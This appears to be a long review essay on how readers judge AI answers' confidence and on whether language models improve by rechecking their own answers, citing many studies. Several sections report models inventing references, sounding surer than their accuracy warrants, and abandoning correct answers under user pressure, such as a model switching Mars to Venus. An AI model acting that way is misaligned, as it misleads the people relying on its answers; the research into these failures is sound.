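Lowering every rating can improve a reader's calibration, but not their resolution, which is how well their ratings separate true answers from false ones. Researchers who show people only false answers can't tell these two improvements apart, because any loss of trust looks like an improvement.

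### Beliefs about machines

People expect machines to be confident. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments. In most of them, participants watched an agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the agent chose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. Each participant watched both "another person" and a "robot". The same formulas, fitted to an earlier participant's results, determined both agents' speed and accuracy.

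| What the agent did | Machine's rating | Person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Found a pattern, at human speed | 54 | 46 |
| Found a pattern, at machine speed | 64 | 52 |
| Found a pattern, with no picture of the agent | 57 | 48 |
| Said which country had more people | 63 | 59 |
| Named the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

The effect is clearest in the fourth experiment, a quiz about countries. Every answer came from a person who had taken the quiz earlier. The researchers randomly labeled half of that person's answers as coming from a computer algorithm, and participants rated those answers as 4 points more confident.

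In the first experiment, people rated the agent's confidence higher when it answered quickly and when it was right. They gave higher ratings on easy trials than on hard ones only when the agent answered correctly. People's own confidence follows a similar pattern, since someone who makes a mistake on an easy item often notices it. People also saw extra confidence in machines beyond what these cues explained. This effect was strongest at the start and shrank as they watched, but it didn't disappear.

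For judging emotions, the overall difference disappeared, but people rated whichever they watched second as more confident, by 73 to 69 when that was the human and by 71 to 67 when it was the algorithm. Some participants said afterward that the humans' choices had surprised them. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people start out expecting humans to be better at reading faces, then think more highly of the algorithm after seeing humans make mistakes.

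The last experiment tested this explanation by changing what people believed about accuracy. Participants first watched two algorithms make choices, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%, and learned after each choice whether it was right. The researchers then set both algorithms to 65% accuracy and asked participants to rate how confident each one seemed. The formerly better algorithm was rated 59 and the other 55. Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect how confident an agent seems, but a 25-point difference in past accuracy moved the ratings by only about 4 points, which is less than the gap between robots and people in the first experiment. The researchers think a more general expectation that machines are confident may also contribute.

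People can think an adviser is sure without believing the advice, so one experiment measured belief directly. Participants looked for the pattern themselves, then saw the choice of another person or an algorithm and could change their own. When the two choices differed, participants switched about 30% of the time, and the odds of switching were about four times as high for an algorithm's advice as for a person's. The two kinds of adviser were equally accurate, so participants had no good reason to favor the algorithm.

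None of these agents was a chatbot, and none wrote explanations or stated its confidence. Each experiment included between 52 and 113 people. The results show the preconceptions people have about an answer before they read it.

### Length and wording

Readers get much more information when a model explains its answer, but they don't use it well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the model's confidence, which readers could not see. For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the token probability of the chosen letter. For short trivia answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

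They defined two gaps:

- The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The researchers measured it by comparing the two calibration errors.
- The discrimination gap is the difference in how well readers and the model separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was about 0.29, far higher than the model's. The table shows how well readers and the model each distinguished right answers from wrong ones when readers saw the model's ordinary explanations.

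| Model | Questions | Model's AUROC | Readers' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities therefore held useful information about their errors that the explanations did not pass on.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the calibration gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who had learned from everyday use that chat systems are usually right would look overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on average confidence.

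A second set of experiments changed the explanations. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Readers' confidence rose as the wording became more certain, as it should. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help readers spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

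Each model had written all three wordings regardless of its confidence, so readers could not tell from the wording which answers were right. To see whether accurate wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" with a low token probability. Both gaps became much smaller, though readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models. This shows that readers can use verbal hedges when the hedges match the model's confidence.

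Matched wording improved people's ratings, but it did not make the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that the model was probably wrong, but few knew enough to find the right answer. They might have gained more if they could have looked it up or left the question blank.

The researchers offer two explanations for why models sound surer than their token probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences among replies, and people prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. Both are conjectures, but the second agrees with the earlier finding that models were less confident when researchers asked for an estimate without the answers.

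### Fluency and a friendly tone

Polished writing used to take effort and some knowledge of the subject, so readers had a reason to treat it as a sign of quality. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that this reason no longer holds, because language models let anyone produce professional-sounding text about anything with almost no effort. The paper uses the term "fluency trap" for readers' continued reliance on polish when it no longer distinguishes experts from others.

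*Lost Before Translation* (2026) shows that rewriting alone can make a text more believable. AI systems passed a hedged and an assertive scientific text about artificial sweeteners from one to another about a hundred times, and people then rated the first and last versions. Readers rated the last version of each text as more credible, though the process had added no evidence about sweeteners. They also thought its level of confidence was more appropriate, with the mean rating rising from 3.72 to 4.74 for the hedged text and from 3.65 to 4.41 for the assertive one. However, they did not become more willing to use sweeteners.

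A conversational style can also make false information seem more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried out what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational replies found them more credible, even when the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

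Because the assistant was always wrong, this experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people trust correct information more. If it does, the style raises trust in general, which would help readers of a reliable model and harm readers of an unreliable one.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and could check its answers. A warm manner made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and report that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its false answers. A chatbot can be polite without being warm, and polite phrasing may even make it easier to disagree. Until someone tests both in the same experiment, a warning about "friendly"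 chatbots is too broad.

### Whether showing uncertainty helps

If readers pick up confidence from wording, a developer could have the model say when it is unsure. People respond strongly to such statements. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on how it began.

| Words before the answer | How often people relied on it |
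|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

People treated "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" quite differently, though many writers would use them interchangeably. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 judgments, so the small differences are uncertain. The task used made-up phrases instead of a real model's replies, so it shows how people read hedges but not whether hedges help them find errors.

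In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included first-person hedges such as the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

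The second experiment by Sun and colleagues had a less encouraging result. People answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and gave the probability that they were right. Some then saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, alone or with the model's stated confidence, and could revise their answer and probability. A control group could revise theirs without seeing a model's answer.

Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, about 4 points at the start, increased by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 if they also saw the model's confidence. Adding the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone. The effects varied widely around these averages, and the next table gives them as changes in percentage points compared with the control group.

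| | Accuracy, answer shown | Overconfidence, answer shown | Accuracy, confidence also shown | Overconfidence, confidence also shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident readers | +8.6 | +7.0 | +11.9 | +14.1 |
| More confident readers | +2.2 | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.7 |
| Model 80% to 90% confident | −3.3 | +13.3 | −2.8 | +16.0 |
| Model over 90% confident | +10.3 | −0.5 | +12.5 | +4.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit and the harm occurred among readers who had been less sure of their own answer, and more confident readers hardly changed theirs.

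The last two rows show why the confidence figure helped so little. Adding the change in accuracy to the change in overconfidence gives the change in readers' confidence. When people saw only the answer, they couldn't tell how confident the model was, and their own confidence rose by about 10 points whether the model was over 90% confident or less. When they also saw the figure, their confidence rose by 17 points for answers above 90% and by 13 points for the others. Readers took a stated confidence of 80% to 90% as a reason to be more confident, even though answers at that level did not improve their accuracy.

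The hedges in Sunnie Kim's study made it clear to readers that the system was uncertain. Sun's models rarely hedged, and even a stated confidence of 90% often corresponded to an accuracy closer to 60%. Steyvers avoided this problem by converting the model's token probability into wording that readers would recognize as low, medium or high confidence. Showing uncertainty can therefore help readers if it separates right answers from wrong ones and if they understand it as intended. Readers may misinterpret a raw figure from an overconfident model even when it does separate right answers from wrong ones.

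### When overconfidence costs the reader something

People in Sun's experiment became both more accurate and more overconfident, so they may have been better or worse off overall. If someone only has to pick an answer, only accuracy matters. But if they must also decide how much money or effort to commit, overconfidence leads them to commit too much. Sun and colleagues built an economic model of this choice and concluded that the harm from overconfidence can outweigh the gain in accuracy.

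A simple example shows how the two can be weighed. Suppose a person chooses a stake *x*, earns *x* if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, and pays a cost of *x*²/2 either way. With a true chance *p* of being right, the best stake is *p*. A person who is overconfident by *b* stakes *p* + *b* instead, and earns on average:

*p*(*p* + *b*) − (*p* + *b*)²/2 = (*p*² − *b*²)/2

Someone with 66% accuracy and 4 points of overconfidence earns about 0.22 on average. If seeing a model's answer and stated confidence raises these to 73% and 12 points, the person earns 0.26, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the added overconfidence. But if the same person sees one of the model's less confident answers, accuracy falls to about 63%, overconfidence rises to 20 points, and average earnings drop to 0.18. The result also depends on the costs. Overconfidence would reduce earnings more if people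 changed their stake more sharply in response to their confidence.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In a later paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied other parts of a reply that readers might use to judge it. They first watched people think aloud as they used an AI system to answer factual questions, then ran an experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the system whether it was right or wrong, which agrees with what Steyvers and colleagues found about length. But people relied less on wrong answers when the reply gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

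Sources and contradictions may help readers judge an answer because even someone who knows nothing about the subject can open a link or notice that two sentences can't both be true. An explanation with neither gives that reader nothing to check, and a confident argument for a wrong answer can look just like one for a right answer.

A list of references can also mislead readers who don't open them. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes a study of chatbots' health answers in which researchers asked each chatbot for ten scientific references. The median completeness score was 40%, and none of 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list. The errors ranged from wrong authors and broken links to papers that did not exist. AIhub points out that references look like proof, so a neat list gives a lay reader little reason to doubt the text above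 it.

Liao and Sundar's experiment suggests that checking matters more than a reminder to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a verification button before continuing, could choose to click one, or had no way to check. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among participants who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

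Nearly half of participants verified the information when they had the option. They may have been more skeptical to begin with, so a comparison with the rest would partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. Yazan and colleagues found such a divide in their own experiment, where some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Requiring users to click the button avoids this problem but slows everyone down. It is also unclear whether verification would leave people's trust in correct answers intact, because Liao and Sundar's assistant never gave any.

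### Rejecting correct answers

Most of these studies focus on people who believe too much, but people also reject correct answers. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as accurate as a person's. Colombatto and Fleming note this earlier research, though their own participants showed the opposite tendency. Both findings can be true because people's attitudes toward algorithms vary with the task and with whether they have just seen the algorithm fail.

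A label can be enough to make people reject a claim. In experiments discussed in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. *Beyond "Made with AI"* calls this a "transparency penalty". Readers who apply this penalty are like the second reader in the table of 100 answers, who rejects both right and wrong answers.

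People also lose accuracy when they overrule a model on subjects they know little about. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, the model was right 39% of the time, and both were wrong in the remaining 28%. The loss was small, and the participants knew little about the subjects. A specialist might well correct more errors than they introduce.

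Believing that you are a specialist isn't enough to judge a model's answers well, however. At the end of the study, people estimated how well they would do on each topic. Those who expected to get more than half the questions right were not significantly better at telling which of the model's answers were correct. The confident readers in Sun's experiment gained only 2 or 3 points of accuracy from seeing a model's answers, because they barely changed their own.

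Strong hedges carry the same risk. Suppose a model wrote "I'm not sure, maybe it's" before 100 answers, 60 of which were right. If people relied on only 4% of them, as in the trivia task, they would reject about 58 right answers. That is sensible if they can easily look up the answer elsewhere, but if they can only guess, they would have done well to use the hedged answer. A developer who adds hedges to avoid blame for errors can therefore leave users worse off than one who adds them only where the model is likely to be wrong.

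### What a reader can check without expert knowledge

The most useful cues are ones that a reader can test, and references are the easiest because anyone can check whether a link works, whether the paper exists and whether it makes the claim. In the study of literature reviews described earlier, GPT-4o invented about 20% of its references, so someone who checked three at random would have had a roughly even chance of finding at least one fake. Finding three real papers would not have shown that the rest were real, and a real paper may say something other than what the model reports. Readers should start with the source for the claim that matters most to them.

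Dates and places are also easy to check. The errors Full Fact's staff found often involved a rule that had changed or that applied in only one part of the UK. A reader doesn't need to understand benefits law to see that an official page is more recent than the one the model cites, or that it covers Scotland and not England. If a reply cites nothing, the reader can't assume the model searched.

A model's answer is worth checking even when its explanation reads smoothly. A contradiction in the explanation is a further reason to check, but it does not prove that the answer is wrong. In one physics question from the study by Steyvers and colleagues, two carts collide and stick together. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, but still correctly concluded that they would have the same velocity.

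Asking another chat system is quick and needs no expertise. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, although careful people may be more likely both to consult other sources and to be accurate. If two systems give answers that can't both be true, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models from different companies often had trouble with the same trivia questions. Language models also showed a stronger truth bias than people when Markowitz and Hancock asked them to judge messages, calling between 67% and 99% of the messages true.

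A reader can also base their initial trust in an answer on how often models err on that kind of question. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that telling users a system's overall accuracy could keep them from overestimating its confidence. That figure applies only to questions like those in the test and doesn't identify which answers are wrong, but it helps a reader decide how carefully to check an answer. A reader can accept a 10% chance of error when choosing a film, but should check an answer about a dose of medicine however sure it sounds.

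## Asking a model to recheck its answer without new information

A user who doubts a model's answer can ask the model to recheck it. The model rereads the question and its answer, then keeps or changes the answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new information, such as web search results, the output of code or feedback on whether it was right. Some applications run this step automatically and show the user only the second answer.

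A model that rechecks its answers can correct wrong ones and also change right ones to wrong. The overall effect on accuracy depends on how often it makes each kind of change and on how many answers were right at first.

### When a recheck raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right the first time, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

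change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and, when asked to recheck them, corrects 15% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. It corrects three answers and spoils four, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

A recheck raises accuracy only if the first term is larger than the second, which means:

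*c* ÷ *f* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is 1 for a model with 50% accuracy, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A more accurate model therefore has to be more selective about which answers it changes. Zhang (2026) notes in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that rechecking can help one model and hurt another even when both have the same two rates.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured how often eleven models corrected their wrong answers and spoiled their right ones. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Llama-3-8B corrected 45% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 71% to 78%. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 24% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 3% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Because it started with about 15 right answers for every wrong one, it had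 to be about 15 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to maintain its accuracy, and it was only about seven times as likely. With Llama's rates, its accuracy would have fallen by about 5 percentage points.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds. If *c* and *f* stay the same, accuracy approaches *c* ÷ (*c* + *f*), the level at which each round corrects as many answers as it spoils. If *c* is 15% and *f* is 5%, this limit is 75%. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 63% and then 65.4%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 79% and then 78.2%. A single recheck raises accuracy only if the model's first-pass accuracy is below the limit.

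### Why some early gains disappeared

Several papers from 2023 reported that models improved a lot by reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on the experimenters checking each answer against the correct one and stopping the review as soon as the model got it right. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, which sets *f* to zero, so accuracy could not fall.

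Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with this hint and without it.

| Model and test | First answer | Review stops at the right answer | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Each common-sense question has five options. Suppose that for each question GPT-3.5 got wrong, a program tried up to two of the other four options at random, stopping if it found the right one. It would correct half of the wrong answers and reach about 88% accuracy, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with the hint. GPT-3.5's improvement with the hint is therefore weak evidence that it could find its own mistakes.

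Without the hint, GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on the same questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it toward another option. They conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text that included a set of given words. With the original prompts, reviewing its answer raised the model's score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues moved the more informative instructions from the review into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 82, and review lowered the score to 75.

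*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found these two problems in several well-known papers. It concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself through prompts alone, under fair conditions, on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. Models also corrected errors well when they had reliable external feedback, or after developers had trained them to do so on large numbers of examples.

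Yang and colleagues published milder results later in 2024. Seven of their eleven models improved on the school math problems, most of them by 2 points or less. Their review prompt asked the question again without suggesting that the model look for problems.

### How the request is worded

Yang and colleagues then changed the review prompt for Llama-3-8B. In one version they stressed confidence in correct answers, and in another they told the model to find errors. The last column shows the formula's result for the model's first-pass accuracy of 71% on school math.

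| Review prompt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the question again | 45% | 8% | +7 points |
| Stresses confidence | 33% | 7% | +5 points |
| Tells the model to find errors | 48% | 22% | −2 points |

When the researchers told the model to find errors, it corrected slightly more wrong answers than when they just repeated the question, but it also changed almost three times as many right answers to wrong ones.

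Zhang compared five instructions to recheck an answer, applying each to the same first answers from eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with the neutral wording, and fell more with the instructions that pushed models harder to switch.

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 two-choice questions about causes and about whether an argument is valid. The models got 62% to 70% right. After being asked to "Please think again carefully", GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral became less accurate, but GPT-4o did not. Pawitan and Holmes also tried a prompt explaining that they always ask for a double-check, and found that the wording affected how often models changed their answers.

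Models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often they changed their answers. On the questions about arguments, an older version of GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. Stated confidence did little to predict these changes. GPT-4 Turbo gave 100% confidence to every answer about the arguments, yet often changed them when asked to think again.

Changing the review procedure may help even when improving the wording doesn't. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that the usual review methods mostly lowered accuracy in tests of four models on five sets of reasoning problems. Having the model first distill the task into a more abstract form gave the best results after one round.

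### Tests on newer models

Tests of newer models have not settled the question. Zhang's September 2026 tests covered 29 open models, some of which reason in writing before they answer. Rechecking lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school math, and 9 of 26 on questions about inferring causes from correlations.

One of the largest gains in these tests is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 17% to 43%, with the model correcting 381 answers and making 44 correct ones wrong. But Yang and colleagues got 71% from the older Llama-3-8B on its first attempt at the same test. Zhang's first pass probably understated what the model could do, the same problem Kamoi and colleagues found in earlier work.

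The more accurate a model already is, the harder it is to break even by rechecking. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small reasoning model, got 1,220 of 1,319 math problems right, then corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones when it rechecked. It was about 11 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but needed to be 12 times as likely to break even. A length limit cut off about half of its first attempts at reasoning, so the result may not hold when the model can finish.

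Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that self-correction helped more on tasks where a model can check its own answer. In one task, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. The table compares this task with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The last two columns are derived from the published results.

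| Model and task | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, formulas | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
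| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |

When rechecking, the models almost never replaced a correct solution to a formula with a wrong one. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro did this to very few of its right answers, but its score rose by only about a point, which was not statistically significant. Rechecking helped more on the types of BBEH problem that two other language models had judged easier to verify.

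When most first answers are wrong, even a nearly random second guess can raise the score. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20% because so few of its first answers had been right.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors. The test used 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and three models, none of them recent.

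| Model | Right at first | Errors | Corrected on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 168 | 45 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 43 (29%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 5 (17%) |

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. GPT-3.5 mostly made calculation errors, which a second attempt can fix, while DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. The idea is plausible, but the models themselves classified the errors. DeepSeek also made so few errors that its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. Among the models that Yang and colleagues tested, accuracy was not clearly related to the correction rate. Llama-3-70B got 91% of the GSM8K problems right and corrected 48% of its errors, while DeepSeek-7B got 61% right and corrected only 6%.

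Li had the models review only their wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether rechecking every answer would have raised overall accuracy. GPT-3.5's corrections would have been canceled out if it had also changed 45 of its 332 right answers (14%) to wrong ones. For DeepSeek, five of 470 (about 1%) would have been enough. Even if both models corrected the same share of their errors, DeepSeek could spoil a much smaller share of its right answers before its accuracy fell.

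Li also asked the models whether their wrong solutions contained an error. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 82% of them and Claude for 10%, but the two models then corrected similar shares. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, so these figures don't show that GPT-3.5 was better at recognizing errors.

### Defending its own answer

A recheck can fail when the model is overconfident in what it has already written. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by changing only who appeared to have given an answer. A chat model receives the conversation as a single text, with markers separating the user's parts from the assistant's, so researchers can put the same answer in either place.

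For each multiple-choice question, they showed the model each of the four options in turn, either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the option was correct. The table shows how much more confident the model was when the answer appeared to be its own.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
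| Probability of the word "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. For the open models, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the assistant's, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. It was between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

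Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. That would often be sensible in ordinary use, because a model usually picks the option it rates most likely. Here, however, the researchers had chosen the answers, and three out of four were wrong.

One paper recommends showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model for its confidence. This improved calibration by up to 26 points, and it also helped on open questions. But when three quarters of the answers are wrong, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve calibration. A model that is usually right, or already underconfident, might gain less or become worse calibrated.

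*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they could correct when the same mistakes came from someone else. On school math problems, the models used almost three times as many words signaling a correction in response to someone else's errors as to their own. But the coding agents described earlier were also overconfident about each other's code, so attachment to one's own work isn't the only source of overconfidence.

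Models can become more confident as they meet opposition. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates among ten models from 2024 and early 2025. After each speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%. The average estimate was 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the closing ones. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or higher.

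Models also grew more confident of winning when they debated identical copies of themselves, from 64% to 75%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, they began at 50% on average but still ended at 57%. People overestimate their chances in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put theirs at 65% on average, though individual debaters differed much more than the models did. Debaters have to argue for one side, so these results may reflect that role more than how a model treats an ordinary factual answer.

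### Giving way to "Are you sure?"

Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a right answer as soon as someone questions it. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues had ten models answer questions from seven tests, then challenged every answer without giving any reason to think it was wrong. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points. The table shows the results for each challenge.

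| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you absolutely certain about that? | 21% | 31% | −7 points |
| Are you sure? | 25% | 36% | −8 points |
| A user with a PhD disagrees | 44% | 58% | −18 points |
| The user's teacher said it was wrong | 52% | 64% | −23 points |
| I don't think so, are you sure? | 54% | 69% | −23 points |

All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they had some ability to distinguish weak answers. They still lost accuracy because they had more right answers to begin with and sometimes replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one. Laban and colleagues contrast this with research on students, who usually raise their exam scores when they change answers after reflection. But students choose which answers to revisit, and the researchers challenged every answer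 the models gave.

A model is sometimes right to reconsider an answer because a user challenges it. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a knowledgeable user challenges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the user challenges 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones. A challenged answer then has only a 40% chance of being right, so the model should take the challenge seriously. In the experiments, a challenge gave no information about whether the answer was right, so a model that never changed its answers would have lost no accuracy.

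In later tests, some models responded well to "Are you sure?" In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 right answers to 174 after being asked, correcting seven wrong answers and changing two right ones to wrong. Another model in the same test fell from 133 right answers to 67.

Small models still give way easily under pressure. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested one Qwen model and one Llama model. When a user pressured them, they replaced about 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, and corrected only about 13% and 14% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge would raise accuracy only if less than a quarter of a model's original answers were right. Plain doubt swayed Qwen more than an appeal to authority did, while Llama gave way most to emotional appeals, so a model that resists one kind of pressure may not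 resist another.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that when a user disagrees with a model and proposes a different short factual answer, the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the persuasive effect. Challenges that proposed no alternative still led models to abandon right answers, but neither these challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones.

Reasoning in writing doesn't reliably keep a model from giving up a correct answer either. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes a conversation in which Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet. When the user replied that most people disagreed, the model switched to Venus, citing the supposed consensus. The paper also gives an example of GPT-5.1 abandoning a right answer after simple questioning.

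*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that the most common failure among strong reasoning models was switching to a wrong final answer while their written reasoning still supported the right one. The reasoning remained correct through eight rounds of pressure. Researchers who record only the final answer can't tell whether the reasoning changed too.

### Both failures in one experiment

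The same model can hold to some answers too firmly and doubt others too much. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then showed it advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers chose whether the advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or was neutral. In half of the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

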